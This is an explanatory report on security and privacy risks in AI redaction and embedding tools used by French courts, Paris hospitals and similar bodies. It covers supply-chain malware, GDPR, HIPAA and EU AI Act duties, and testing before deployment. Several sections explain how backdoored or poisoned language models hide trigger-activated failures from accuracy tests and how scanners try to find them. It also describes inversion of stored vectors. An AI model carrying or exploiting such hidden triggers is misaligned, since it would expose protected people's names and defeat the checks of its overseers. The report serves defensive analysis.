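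Slides from a training event, the Cour de cassation's *La numérisation et l'anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), show how the court redacts decisions before they go online. Software marks names, addresses, telephone numbers, bank accounts and other identifying details. Staff then use a separate program, also built at the court, to review the most important and sensitive decisions and a small random sample of the others. Most of the less sensitive decisions therefore go online without anyone reading the redacted version.

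Random checks are good at finding common errors but can easily miss a fault that affects one person. The court doesn't publish the size of its sample. Suppose staff read 5% of the less sensitive decisions, and a tampered model fails to remove one surname that appears in ten of those decisions. The chance that staff read at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the name appears in only one decision, the chance is 5%.

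The slides don't name the pre-trained model behind the software, so an outsider can't tell whose vectors it depends on. More is public about the early work. *Pushing open data from inside a legal publisher (2019)* describes how the court shared methods with a legal publisher that year. A team at the publisher, including an engineer who blogs as pommedeterresautee (2020), sped up Flair, an open-source library for finding names in text, so that processing the whole archive on one graphics card took under three days instead of about 30.

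Etalab, a French government data unit, built a redaction tool for the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The tool's public project description lists both word embeddings and Flair. In *Pseudonymiser des documents grâce à l'IA* (2023), Etalab invites other public bodies to reuse the code. Any that also reused the pre-trained vectors would inherit their faults.

Redaction can also fail to protect people even when the software works perfectly. In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a working group warns that the risk of re-identification is growing even with names removed, and it wants courts to remove addresses, towns and personal dates as well. The group also regards rich court data as essential for training French AI models, so a name the software misses could end up in the training data of models that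 the court doesn't control.

### Redaction in the Paris hospitals

Paris's public hospitals (AP-HP) have published much more about accuracy. Their tool, EDS-Pseudo, replaces identifying details in clinical reports before researchers use them. *Algorithme de pseudonymisation des compte-rendus cliniques* (Wajsbürt, 2024) describes a neural network combined with two kinds of rules. One kind looks for patterns such as telephone numbers, and the other searches the report for details from the patient's structured hospital record.

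If a backdoor made the neural network ignore a patient's surname, the search based on the patient's record could still find it. That search wouldn't protect a relative or neighbour who appears only in the text.

Wajsbürt tested the tool on 348 documents, each converted from PDF by two different programs. The tool removed 99.4% of identifying words, but it removed all of them from only 86.2% of documents, because one missed word in a long report counts against the whole document. It completely removed surnames from 97.2% of documents, so about 2,800 of every 100,000 similar documents would still contain at least part of a surname.

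The hospitals also compared three language models as the starting point for the neural network: the general French model CamemBERT, CamemBERT trained further on 28 million original hospital reports, and a model trained from scratch on 28 million reports whose identifiers the hospitals had already replaced.

| Starting model | F1 | Identifying words removed | Documents with every identifier removed |
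|---|---|---|---|
| General CamemBERT | 96.8 | 97.4% | 68.9% |
| CamemBERT, further trained on original reports | 97.8 | 98.2% | 75.5% |
| New model trained on pseudonymised reports | 97.3 | 97.6% | 69.0% |

These scores are lower than the finished tool's, possibly because the comparison left out the rules. Training on original reports gave the best results but exposed the model to real patients' names, which it might memorise. Training on pseudonymised reports avoided most of that exposure and left the share of fully redacted documents almost unchanged.

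The evidence is mixed on whether training on hospital text improves name-finding. Similar training in Lyon did not improve it, possibly because Lyon used far fewer documents than Paris.

The method of extracting text mattered more than the choice of starting model. When the hospitals extracted text with their own PDF program, the tool fully redacted 93.1% of documents, compared with 75.7% for a standard program. Their program leaves out about 80% of the identifying details, so the neural network has fewer chances to miss one. Wajsbürt also found that gains levelled off at around 1,500 annotated documents.

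AP-HP released a public version of the tool trained on invented examples. This protects patients from anyone who downloads it and tries to extract real names, but this version is less accurate. It fully redacted 63.1% of the test documents and removed every surname from 89.5%. Another hospital would need to test it on its own reports before relying on it. Wajsbürt reports no test of deliberate tampering, so the Paris results don't show how the tool would cope with it.

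### Malicious files on model sites

Hugging Face, the site that hosts both the probation tool's model and the public version of EDS-Pseudo, lets anyone upload a model. Security companies have repeatedly found harmful files there. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a model that gave an attacker full control of the user's computer as soon as it loaded. In that title, "backdoor" means hidden access to a computer, not hidden behaviour in a model's answers.

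*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged about 100 worrying models on Hugging Face, though other security researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests. In Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, JFrog replies that researchers' test files usually avoid causing harm, while these models opened a working connection to the user's machine.

In January 2025, ReversingLabs found two more malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's own scanner had missed. Both were damaged pickle files, which the scanner couldn't properly check, but the harmful code ran before the loading software reached the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and improved its scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than an attack on particular victims.

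The case closest to the work of courts and hospitals came in May 2026. The month before, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and redacts personal information (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone then uploaded a fake version under a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake copied the genuine description almost word for word, then told users to run a script that installed malware on Windows computers.

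The malware stole saved passwords and login sessions, searched for remote-access settings and took screenshots. A screenshot of a clerk's computer could have shown an open case file. The fake reached the top of the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believes the attacker almost certainly inflated the numbers. Most of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked computer-generated.

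A safe format for the weights wouldn't have helped, because the harmful code was in a separate script. Comparing the fake's files with OpenAI's would have exposed it. Neither HiddenLayer nor ReversingLabs names a court or hospital among the victims.

### The compromise of courtroom recording software

In 2024, attackers compromised software made for courts, although it contained no embedding model. Justice AV Solutions (JAVS), an American company, sells recording systems for courtrooms, jails and council chambers, and advertises more than 10,000 installations. Solak, Elkins and colleagues (2024), of the security company Rapid7, found that an installer for the JAVS Viewer program gave attackers remote control of the computer.

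A Rapid7 customer downloaded an infected installer from the official JAVS website on 5 March. On 2 April, a Twitter user warned publicly that the site was serving malware. Rapid7 began investigating on 10 May after an alert on the customer's system, by which time the infection had lasted 66 days. Three days later, Rapid7 found a second infected installer on the site. The company advised affected users to wipe their computers and change their passwords, because uninstalling the program might leave other malware behind.

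JAVS said it had identified "attempts to replace" the software with a compromised file, and that the attackers had not reached its source code or other releases. According to The Record's *Courtroom recording software compromised with backdoor installer*, the company didn't answer questions about how its account fit with Rapid7's findings. Rapid7 doesn't report how many computers were infected or whether the attackers took any court recordings.

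The case shows a weakness in the advice to compare a download's checksum with the publisher's, because an attacker who can replace a file on the publisher's website may also be able to replace the checksum. The digital signature was a better clue. It carried the name of an unrelated company, Vanguard Tech Limited, so a court that checked for the expected signer would have caught the infected installer.

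### No confirmed attack through an embedding

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed attack on a court, probation service or hospital through an embedding model or its stored vectors. This is reassuring only to the extent that such an attack would be likely to become public.

Suppose the chance that an attack has happened somewhere in these sectors is 10%, before taking the lack of reports into account. If the public would hear about 90% of such attacks, the absence of reports lowers the chance to

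(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

If the public would hear about only 10% of them, the same calculation gives 9.1%, barely below the starting figure. That starting figure is invented, but detection has the same effect whatever figure one chooses.

Attacks on embeddings would probably be hard to detect. Rapid7 discovered the JAVS infection because monitoring software recognises how malware behaves, and the discovery still took more than two months. A tampered embedding model would run normally but omit one note from a list. A thief who inverted stolen vectors would do so on a private computer, and the agency might report the theft as an ordinary data breach without mentioning vectors.

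Another, more reassuring explanation is that most attackers want passwords, money or documents, which they can get far more easily with a fake installer than with a poisoned model. Vectors are worth stealing mainly where the notes themselves are stored elsewhere.

The probation tool had been running for about 18 months by December 2026, and few similar systems appear in public records, so even perfect detection would have found few incidents.

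## What law and official guidance require

Neither the EU nor the US has a law specific to embeddings, so agencies must apply general rules on privacy, product safety and AI. In Europe, the first step is to decide whether a vector or a trained model is personal data. If it isn't, the main legal duties to secure it, limit its use and delete it do not apply.

### When a vector or a model is personal data

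The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Criminal justice bodies follow a separate directive with the same definition.

A vector is arguably equivalent in law to the text it was made from if software can recover that text. The best support for this argument is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. The EDPB reasons that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, because software may be able to extract it. The opinion is about trained models, but the reasoning fits stored vectors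 at least as well, since each vector represents a single passage. Inversion attacks have recovered most of the names in shortened hospital notes, so a vector looks more like a compressed copy of the text than a statistic.

The other argument is that the answer depends on who holds the data. It relies on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the accountants Deloitte, who didn't have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told the shareholders and creditors that it was sharing their comments.

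According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, but that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient. The case arose under the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but it matters to hospitals and courts because the GDPR has identical definitions, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains.

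If a hospital pays an outside company to store the vectors of its notes, the vectors are personal data for the hospital on either argument, because it also has the notes. If the notes contained names, the company could run a public embedding model and probably recover many of them, so the vectors would be personal data for the company too. If the hospital had first replaced the names with codes, inversion would recover only the coded text. The vectors would then be personal data for the company only if it could recognise a patient from details such as a rare illness and a home town.

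The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Deloitte could read the comments, and the dispute was over whether it could tell who wrote them. Someone who has only a vector must first recover the text, which inversion has made much easier. Cost and time also count in deciding which means of identifying a person are reasonably likely to be used, and inversion needs little of either. A contract that forbids the company to try is worth having, but it doesn't bind a thief, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider unintended recipients as well.

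Even if a hospital shows that the data isn't personal data for the company receiving it, the hospital must still tell patients where their data goes. The Court held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, and that it depends on whether the data is personal from that organisation's viewpoint, not the recipient's.

The EDPB considers a trained model anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, the likelihoods of extracting their personal data from the model and of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Abdalla and colleagues expected attackers to link names to diagnoses for at most 0.15% of patients. That rate would probably fail the EDPB's test, though it might pass one based on averages.

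Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only staff can use than for one on a public website. Filters on a model's answers don't protect against someone who has downloaded the weights. An organisation that claims its model is anonymous should keep its threat model and records of who tested the model, when and how. If a regulator can't confirm the claim, it may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

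Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data because they keep only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later rejected that as a general rule, but did not say that every model contains personal data. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the lawyer Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's opinion, and expects national regulators to diverge.

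The opinion also affects agencies that only download models. If a model retains personal data, the organisation using it should check whether the developer processed that data unlawfully, and check more thoroughly when the use is riskier. This check is difficult when the developer publishes no list of its data sources, as with the model behind the English probation tool.

The GDPR's definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a test based on the holder's means of identifying people, but the AI amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 did not change the definition. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office asks whether a "motivated intruder" with ordinary skills and resources could identify somebody. Published inversion software makes this easier because an intruder no longer has to invent the method.

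### The two HIPAA routes to de-identification

HIPAA applies to American hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle their records, but generally not to courts or probation services. It allows two methods of de-identifying health information, and its restrictions do not apply to information de-identified by either method.

HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires a hospital to remove eighteen kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. This works well for a database with a column for each identifier, and partly for a static embedding table, where the hospital can find surnames in the word list and delete their entries. A contextual model or a text embedding has no such entries to delete, so the hospital has to remove the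 identifiers from the notes before training or embedding.

Safe Harbor has no exception for identifiers that the software misses. If a hospital's tool missed as many surnames as the Paris hospitals' tool did, the hospital could not honestly say it had removed every name.

The last of the eighteen identifiers that must be removed under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. A related provision lets a hospital label a de-identified record with a code only if the code is not derived from information about the patient. Because a vector of an identifiable note is derived from such information, a cautious lawyer could object to releasing it under Safe Harbor even if nobody had managed to reconstruct the note from it.

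The second route, Expert Determination, suits embeddings better because the expert can use attack results as evidence. Someone with suitable statistical expertise must determine and document that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient (anyone, if the model is on a public website) could identify a patient from the model, alone or combined with other reasonably available information.

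The choice of recipient can decide the outcome of an expert's risk assessment. An attacker who knew a patient's appointment details could learn far more from the model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested, so an expert who considered only strangers would underestimate the risk.

Federal guidance gives no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk. Experts often put an expiry date on their findings, which makes sense for embeddings because attackers needed to train an inversion model in 2023 but could work without one by 2025.

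An American hospital could satisfy Safe Harbor and still publish a model that European regulators would treat as personal data, because Safe Harbor depends mostly on the procedure followed and the EU test depends on the result.

### Which uses count as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside approval under a law listed in Annex I.

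The court examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding and, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, will not be binding even in final form. The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

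| Use | Likely status | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting judgments | Not high-risk | None |
| Searching case evidence without evaluating it | Not high-risk | None |
| Sorting incoming claims by type of case | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task | None, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system |
| Choosing precedents to fit the facts of a case, or drafting a judgment | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
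| Assessing whether a particular person will reoffend | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Prioritising emergency patients | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's high-risk duties therefore do not apply to most of the tools that researchers have attacked in experiments, such as those for redaction and search. The Act treats redaction as an administrative task, even though a backdoor in a redaction tool could put a protected witness's name online. The European Commission accepts that errors in software that transcribes hearings may affect people's fundamental rights, but, as with redaction, it classifies the software by its purpose. Hospital tools for redaction and simple search are usually not medical devices, so the duties do not usually apply to them either.

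An embedding can still become part of a high-risk system. The Commission gives the example of software that groups related claims, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the judgment. Grouping the claims would be exempt on its own, but the Commission treats the combination as one high-risk system. A human reviewer does not change that, and no system that profiles people can use the exemption for minor tasks.

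Legislators postponed the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A device for prioritising emergency patients could fall under both annexes. The amended Act specifies which approval procedure the device must follow, but not expressly which date applies, so a hospital would be safer planning for the earlier of the two new dates.

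Products on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers copies sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court could therefore install a drafting tool in 2028 that first went on sale in 2027, and use it for two years without the required safeguards. Replacing the tool's embedding model would plausibly count as a significant change, which gives the supplier a reason to keep an old model even when a better-tested one exists.

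The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The amendments removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements but kept medical devices in. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for devices because device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reports that a separate Commission proposal would make device law the main framework.

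### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed, to record where its data came from and how it was prepared, and to check for gaps and biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. By this standard, intensive-care notes from one Boston hospital would poorly represent a rural clinic's patients. But ordinary quality checks would probably miss 250 planted documents among billions, and Article 10 does not specify how far a provider must investigate the training corpus of a model it downloaded.

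Article 15 deals with attacks more directly. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against four kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
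- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality

Model poisoning under Article 15 includes the tampered BERT models that Kurita and colleagues built, and confidentiality attacks should include inversion and membership inference. The general duty to resist attacks by outsiders should also cover text planted in a search index, even though that text is not training data. Article 15 sets no threshold, so a provider has to decide and justify how many triggers to look for and how much leakage to accept.

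A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products. Some suppliers of court software can use this route, but makers of diagnostic tools cannot, because the Act excludes medical devices.

### Guidance from the FDA, NIST, OWASP and a lawyers' regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which excludes most redaction tools and other administrative software. Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components, including open-source ones. Such a list could show that a device uses a particular embedding library, but not whether someone has altered the weights.

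The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model inversion and data leakage among the threats that manufacturers should address. Its recommendations are not binding, but manufacturers that ignore them can expect questions when they apply for approval.

NIST's taxonomy gives agencies and suppliers a common vocabulary for attacks that they can use in contracts, but it sets no requirements. OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses is more practical and recommends vector stores that enforce each user's permissions, checks on the source of every document, and logs of what each search retrieved. Enforcing permissions would stop a search from returning a sealed file to someone who is not allowed to open it.

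The UK government requires its departments, and many public bodies that deal with the public, to publish transparency records for certain algorithmic tools. The requirement is a policy with no statutory penalty, which may help explain why several justice tools still lacked a finished record in September 2026. A record doesn't have to prove that a model is safe.

The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, gives unusually specific advice to firms that run their own models. It warns that people have downloaded malicious models from widely used sites, and tells firms to confirm the integrity of a model's key components and keep control of versions. It treats the weights of a self-hosted model as highly sensitive because an intruder might steal or invert them. It also tells firms to keep logs, be able to return to an earlier version and verify that they have deleted data they no longer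 need. That data includes any index of vectors the firm no longer needs.

Lawyers have a binding duty to protect client confidences, although the Illinois examples are not binding themselves. A firm that loaded client files into an unchecked model would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### Who has to comply

| Rule or guidance | Force | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding | The court or hospital for its own documents, and the model's supplier for its training data |
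| HIPAA | Binding | American hospitals, insurers and their contractors |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Mainly the system's provider, with lighter duties for the court or hospital using it |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | The model's supplier |
| US law on device cybersecurity | Binding | The device's manufacturer |
| EDPB opinion and Commission guidelines | Advisory for agencies, though regulators will probably follow them | Courts, hospitals and suppliers |
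| FDA guidance, NIST taxonomy and OWASP list | Advisory | Manufacturers, developers and agencies |
| UK transparency records | Government policy | Departments and many public bodies |
| Illinois ARDC guide | Advisory, backed by binding professional rules | Lawyers |

A court or hospital that builds its own high-risk tool takes on the provider's duties as well as the user's. The Cour de cassation, which prefers in-house software, would take on both if it built a tool for drafting judgments. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, and the 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of their data protection assessment.

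Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, unless the model is among the most powerful.

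These duties probably don't cover the typical embedding model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than about 10²³ calculations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. An embedding model produces only vectors and is usually much smaller.

The Act also requires suppliers whose models are used in high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendments allow fines for failing to do so. But the European Parliament and Council kept an exemption for anyone who makes a component public under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose model.

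A hospital or software company that downloads a free embedding model usually has no right under the AI Act to information from the model's maker about its training data, known faults or security tests. If the finished system is high-risk, its provider must still show that it has dealt with model poisoning, and must find the evidence itself.

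## What testing before deployment can and cannot establish

A court or hospital would probably start with an accuracy test, running the tool on documents with known answers and counting the errors. This measures ordinary mistakes well but rarely finds tampering, because an attacker can choose when the tool fails.

### Why a good score doesn't rule out tampering

For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 language models with backdoors and compared them with matching models trained without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks was within roughly 2.5% of the clean models'. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports no significant difference in benchmark scores between poisoned and clean models.

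Scores on TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, changed by up to 10% in some models. A buyer could treat an unusual TruthfulQA score as a warning, but only if they had a clean version of the same model for comparison.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors mainly because the test documents seldom contain the trigger. If one document in 100,000 contains it, a test on 3,000 documents has about a 3% chance of including at least one. An attacker who picks a word that has never appeared in the court's files reduces that chance to zero.

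### A redaction tool that passes its test

Suppose a court tests its redaction tool on 3,000 names drawn at random from past judgments, and the tool finds every one. The tool may still miss some names in future. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in the test is (1 − p)^3000. The highest miss rate that would still give a 5% chance of a perfect result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

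If a tool misses none of the 3,000 names in a test, a court can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 0.1% of names. If the tool processes 350,000 names a year, it could still expose up to about 350 of them, though the true number could be far lower.

| Names tested | Misses found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Exposures allowed among 350,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | About 350 |
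| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | About 550 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | About 900 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | About 35 |

To bring the bound below one exposure a year, the court would need a perfect score on about a million names, which is three years of its output.

The calculation also assumes that each name is an independent trial, but the tool tends to find or miss names in the same judgment together, for example when a bad scan garbles a page. In the extreme case, where the tool finds either every name in a judgment or none, 3,000 names from 300 judgments would amount to only 300 trials, and the bound would rise to about 1%, or 3,500 names a year.

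Tampering is a more serious problem, because the bound holds only if future documents resemble the test sample, and an attacker can ensure they don't. For example, a party to a case could put a trigger in a statement that the judge later quotes. The test sample contained no triggers, so a perfect score on it doesn't show how the system will handle that judgment.

The trigger could also be a witness's surname. If the surname appears ten times among the year's 350,000 names, even a random sample of 3,000 of them would have only about an 8% chance of including it.

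### Fixing the files and scanning them for code

The easiest check is to record the checksum of every file, including the tokeniser and configuration, and refuse to run any file that doesn't match. This catches altered copies and keeps the accuracy test relevant, since its results apply only to the files the court tested.

File scanners look for malicious code. *ShadowPickle* (2026) collects the results of two large searches. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 8,400, and the other found 14 among 12,793, or about 1 in 900. Nobody knows how many malicious files the scanners missed, so neither count gives an error rate. *ShadowPickle* also presents three kinds of attack missing from earlier test collections.

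Scanning files for code doesn't reveal behaviour hidden in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a separate method for finding such behaviour.

### Scanning the weights for backdoors

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that a backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples strongly, so it may reveal the trigger when prompted in the right way. They built a scanner that exploits this memorisation.

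The scanner gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It searches these outputs for recurring fragments of text and places each fragment in front of ordinary questions. When a fragment is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the question and give a more predictable answer that differs from its usual one. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the strongest effects and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

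The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, which are harder to detect because their output varies. In the models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%, by the same calculation as for the redaction tool.

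A court can't apply this result directly to its redaction tool, because the scanner works on models that generate text, such as GPT, and many name finders and embedding models follow BERT's design. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it as part of a wider defence. The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the approach on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

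Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that a chatbot model contains a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. If half of the backdoors attackers use are of a kind the scanner can't find, and it catches 88% of the rest, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 0.56%.

Other detectors have similar problems. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for traces that the trigger leaves in a model's weights.

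| Study | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed replies | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Yan and colleagues, three detectors | 69% to 81% | 0% to 17% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after a correction | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |

Before the correction, the weight-based method wrongly flagged two of the six clean models. Both had been trained in smaller steps than the models used to set the alarm threshold. Error rates measured on models trained one way may therefore not hold for models trained another way, and a buyer rarely knows how a publisher trained a model. Yan and colleagues also found that backdoors planted with different training settings were harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons.

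Testers can also try many possible triggers, as in the check described earlier that inserts each rare word into clean sentences. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random vocabulary items plus the real trigger on each model. The real trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. A defender would do worse if the trigger wasn't on the list, as with a phrase of several words. Some of the successes also mean little, such as the real trigger ranking first in a model where 97% of random candidates changed the label.

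Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for backdoor triggers that were concepts, such as a particular year, and assumed they already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

There is less evidence on the models that redaction and search tools use. *PerD* (2022) adapted a detector to 54 BERT-based name finders, so using one on redaction models is at least possible. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the BEAT detector failed against backdoors in a model's look-up table of word vectors.

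Many backdoor scanners need a model with a fixed set of labels, but an embedding model produces only a vector. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) explains this problem for image models. A tester can add a classifier to the model and scan that, but needs suitable labelled data to build it. Software that only compares vectors, as a search tool does, has no classifier to scan.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a research programme that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2019. They found that analysing a model's weights for backdoors is fast but works poorly on large models, and that reconstructing the trigger works better but takes much more computing. Clean models can also acquire accidental triggers from quirks in their training data, so an alarm doesn't prove that somebody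 tampered with the model. Since nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty, a court that gets an alarm should generally replace the model rather than repair it.

### Comparing two independent models

A second model can expose a fault without anyone knowing the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues took a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts didn't include the trigger, so the public model didn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differed sharply when the trigger appeared.

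Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored on average 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. One model was designed to respond to emotional distress with inappropriate romance, a fault that would matter in a mental health service. Prompts containing its trigger averaged 7.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, but similar prompts that didn't set off the behaviour averaged only 0.9. A tester therefore needs prompts fairly close to the trigger, and the test set already included some related prompts.

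For redaction, the court can use a much simpler version by running two name finders from different publishers and removing every name that either one finds. Suppose one misses 0.1% of names and the other 1%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 0.001%, or three or four of the 350,000 names, while the better tool alone would miss 350. If the weaker tool misses half of those 350, about 175 remain. The two tools also need different base models, so they don't share a backdoor.

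This check's main advantage is that it continues after deployment. An accuracy test covers only past documents, but two models running side by side can disagree about a document that an attacker submitted yesterday. Staff could review the disagreements, which would also limit unnecessary redaction. If the models disagreed on 2% of the names, staff would have 7,000 cases a year to review, which would take about 58 hours at 30 seconds each. A probation service could likewise run searches through two embedding models and check the notes that only one returned.

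### Attacking one's own model and vectors

An agency that trains a model on its own files can run a privacy audit, in which it attacks the model before anyone else does. It sets aside some records before training, then tests whether the trained model gives sensitive details from the training records a higher probability than similar details from the records it set aside. A higher probability is a sign that the model has memorised details from the training records.

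Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give useful guidance on how to run such a test. They remove the rest of the record from the prompt where they can, so that the model can't simply copy the answer. They also rank the real detail among invented alternatives of the same type, and score an untrained model for comparison, because a small test can show apparent leakage by chance. Their summary measure is

leakage = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

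This measure is 0 at chance and 1 when the test separates training records from others perfectly. The absolute value matters because some privacy defences overcorrect, so that the model assigns lower probability to its training details than to unfamiliar ones. An AUC of 0.3 reveals as much as an AUC of 0.7, because an attacker can reverse every guess, and the formula gives 0.4 for both.

Average results can hide individuals who are badly exposed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack did barely better than chance overall but identified some patients' records almost perfectly. Those patients were disproportionately from under-represented groups. If an attack has an AUC of 0.5 for 990 patients and 1.0 for another ten, the average is 0.505. An audit should therefore report the worst results for individuals as well as the average.

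Testing stored vectors is simpler, because the agency has the original text. It can run published inversion attacks on a sample of vectors, using the same embedding model, and count how many names, addresses and illnesses the attacks recover. It should compare the results with guesses made without the vectors, and include an attacker who knows which defence is in use. Because vec2text did well on shortened hospital notes, an agency that stores similar vectors without a defence should expect the attacks to recover many such details.

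In both tests, a successful attack proves that there is a leak, but without differential privacy at a small ε, a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one could succeed.

### An assurance case for the redaction tool

These checks produce different kinds of evidence, and a court needs a way to decide whether together they are enough. One option is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) notes that guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute also organises explanations of AI systems into claims, arguments and evidence.

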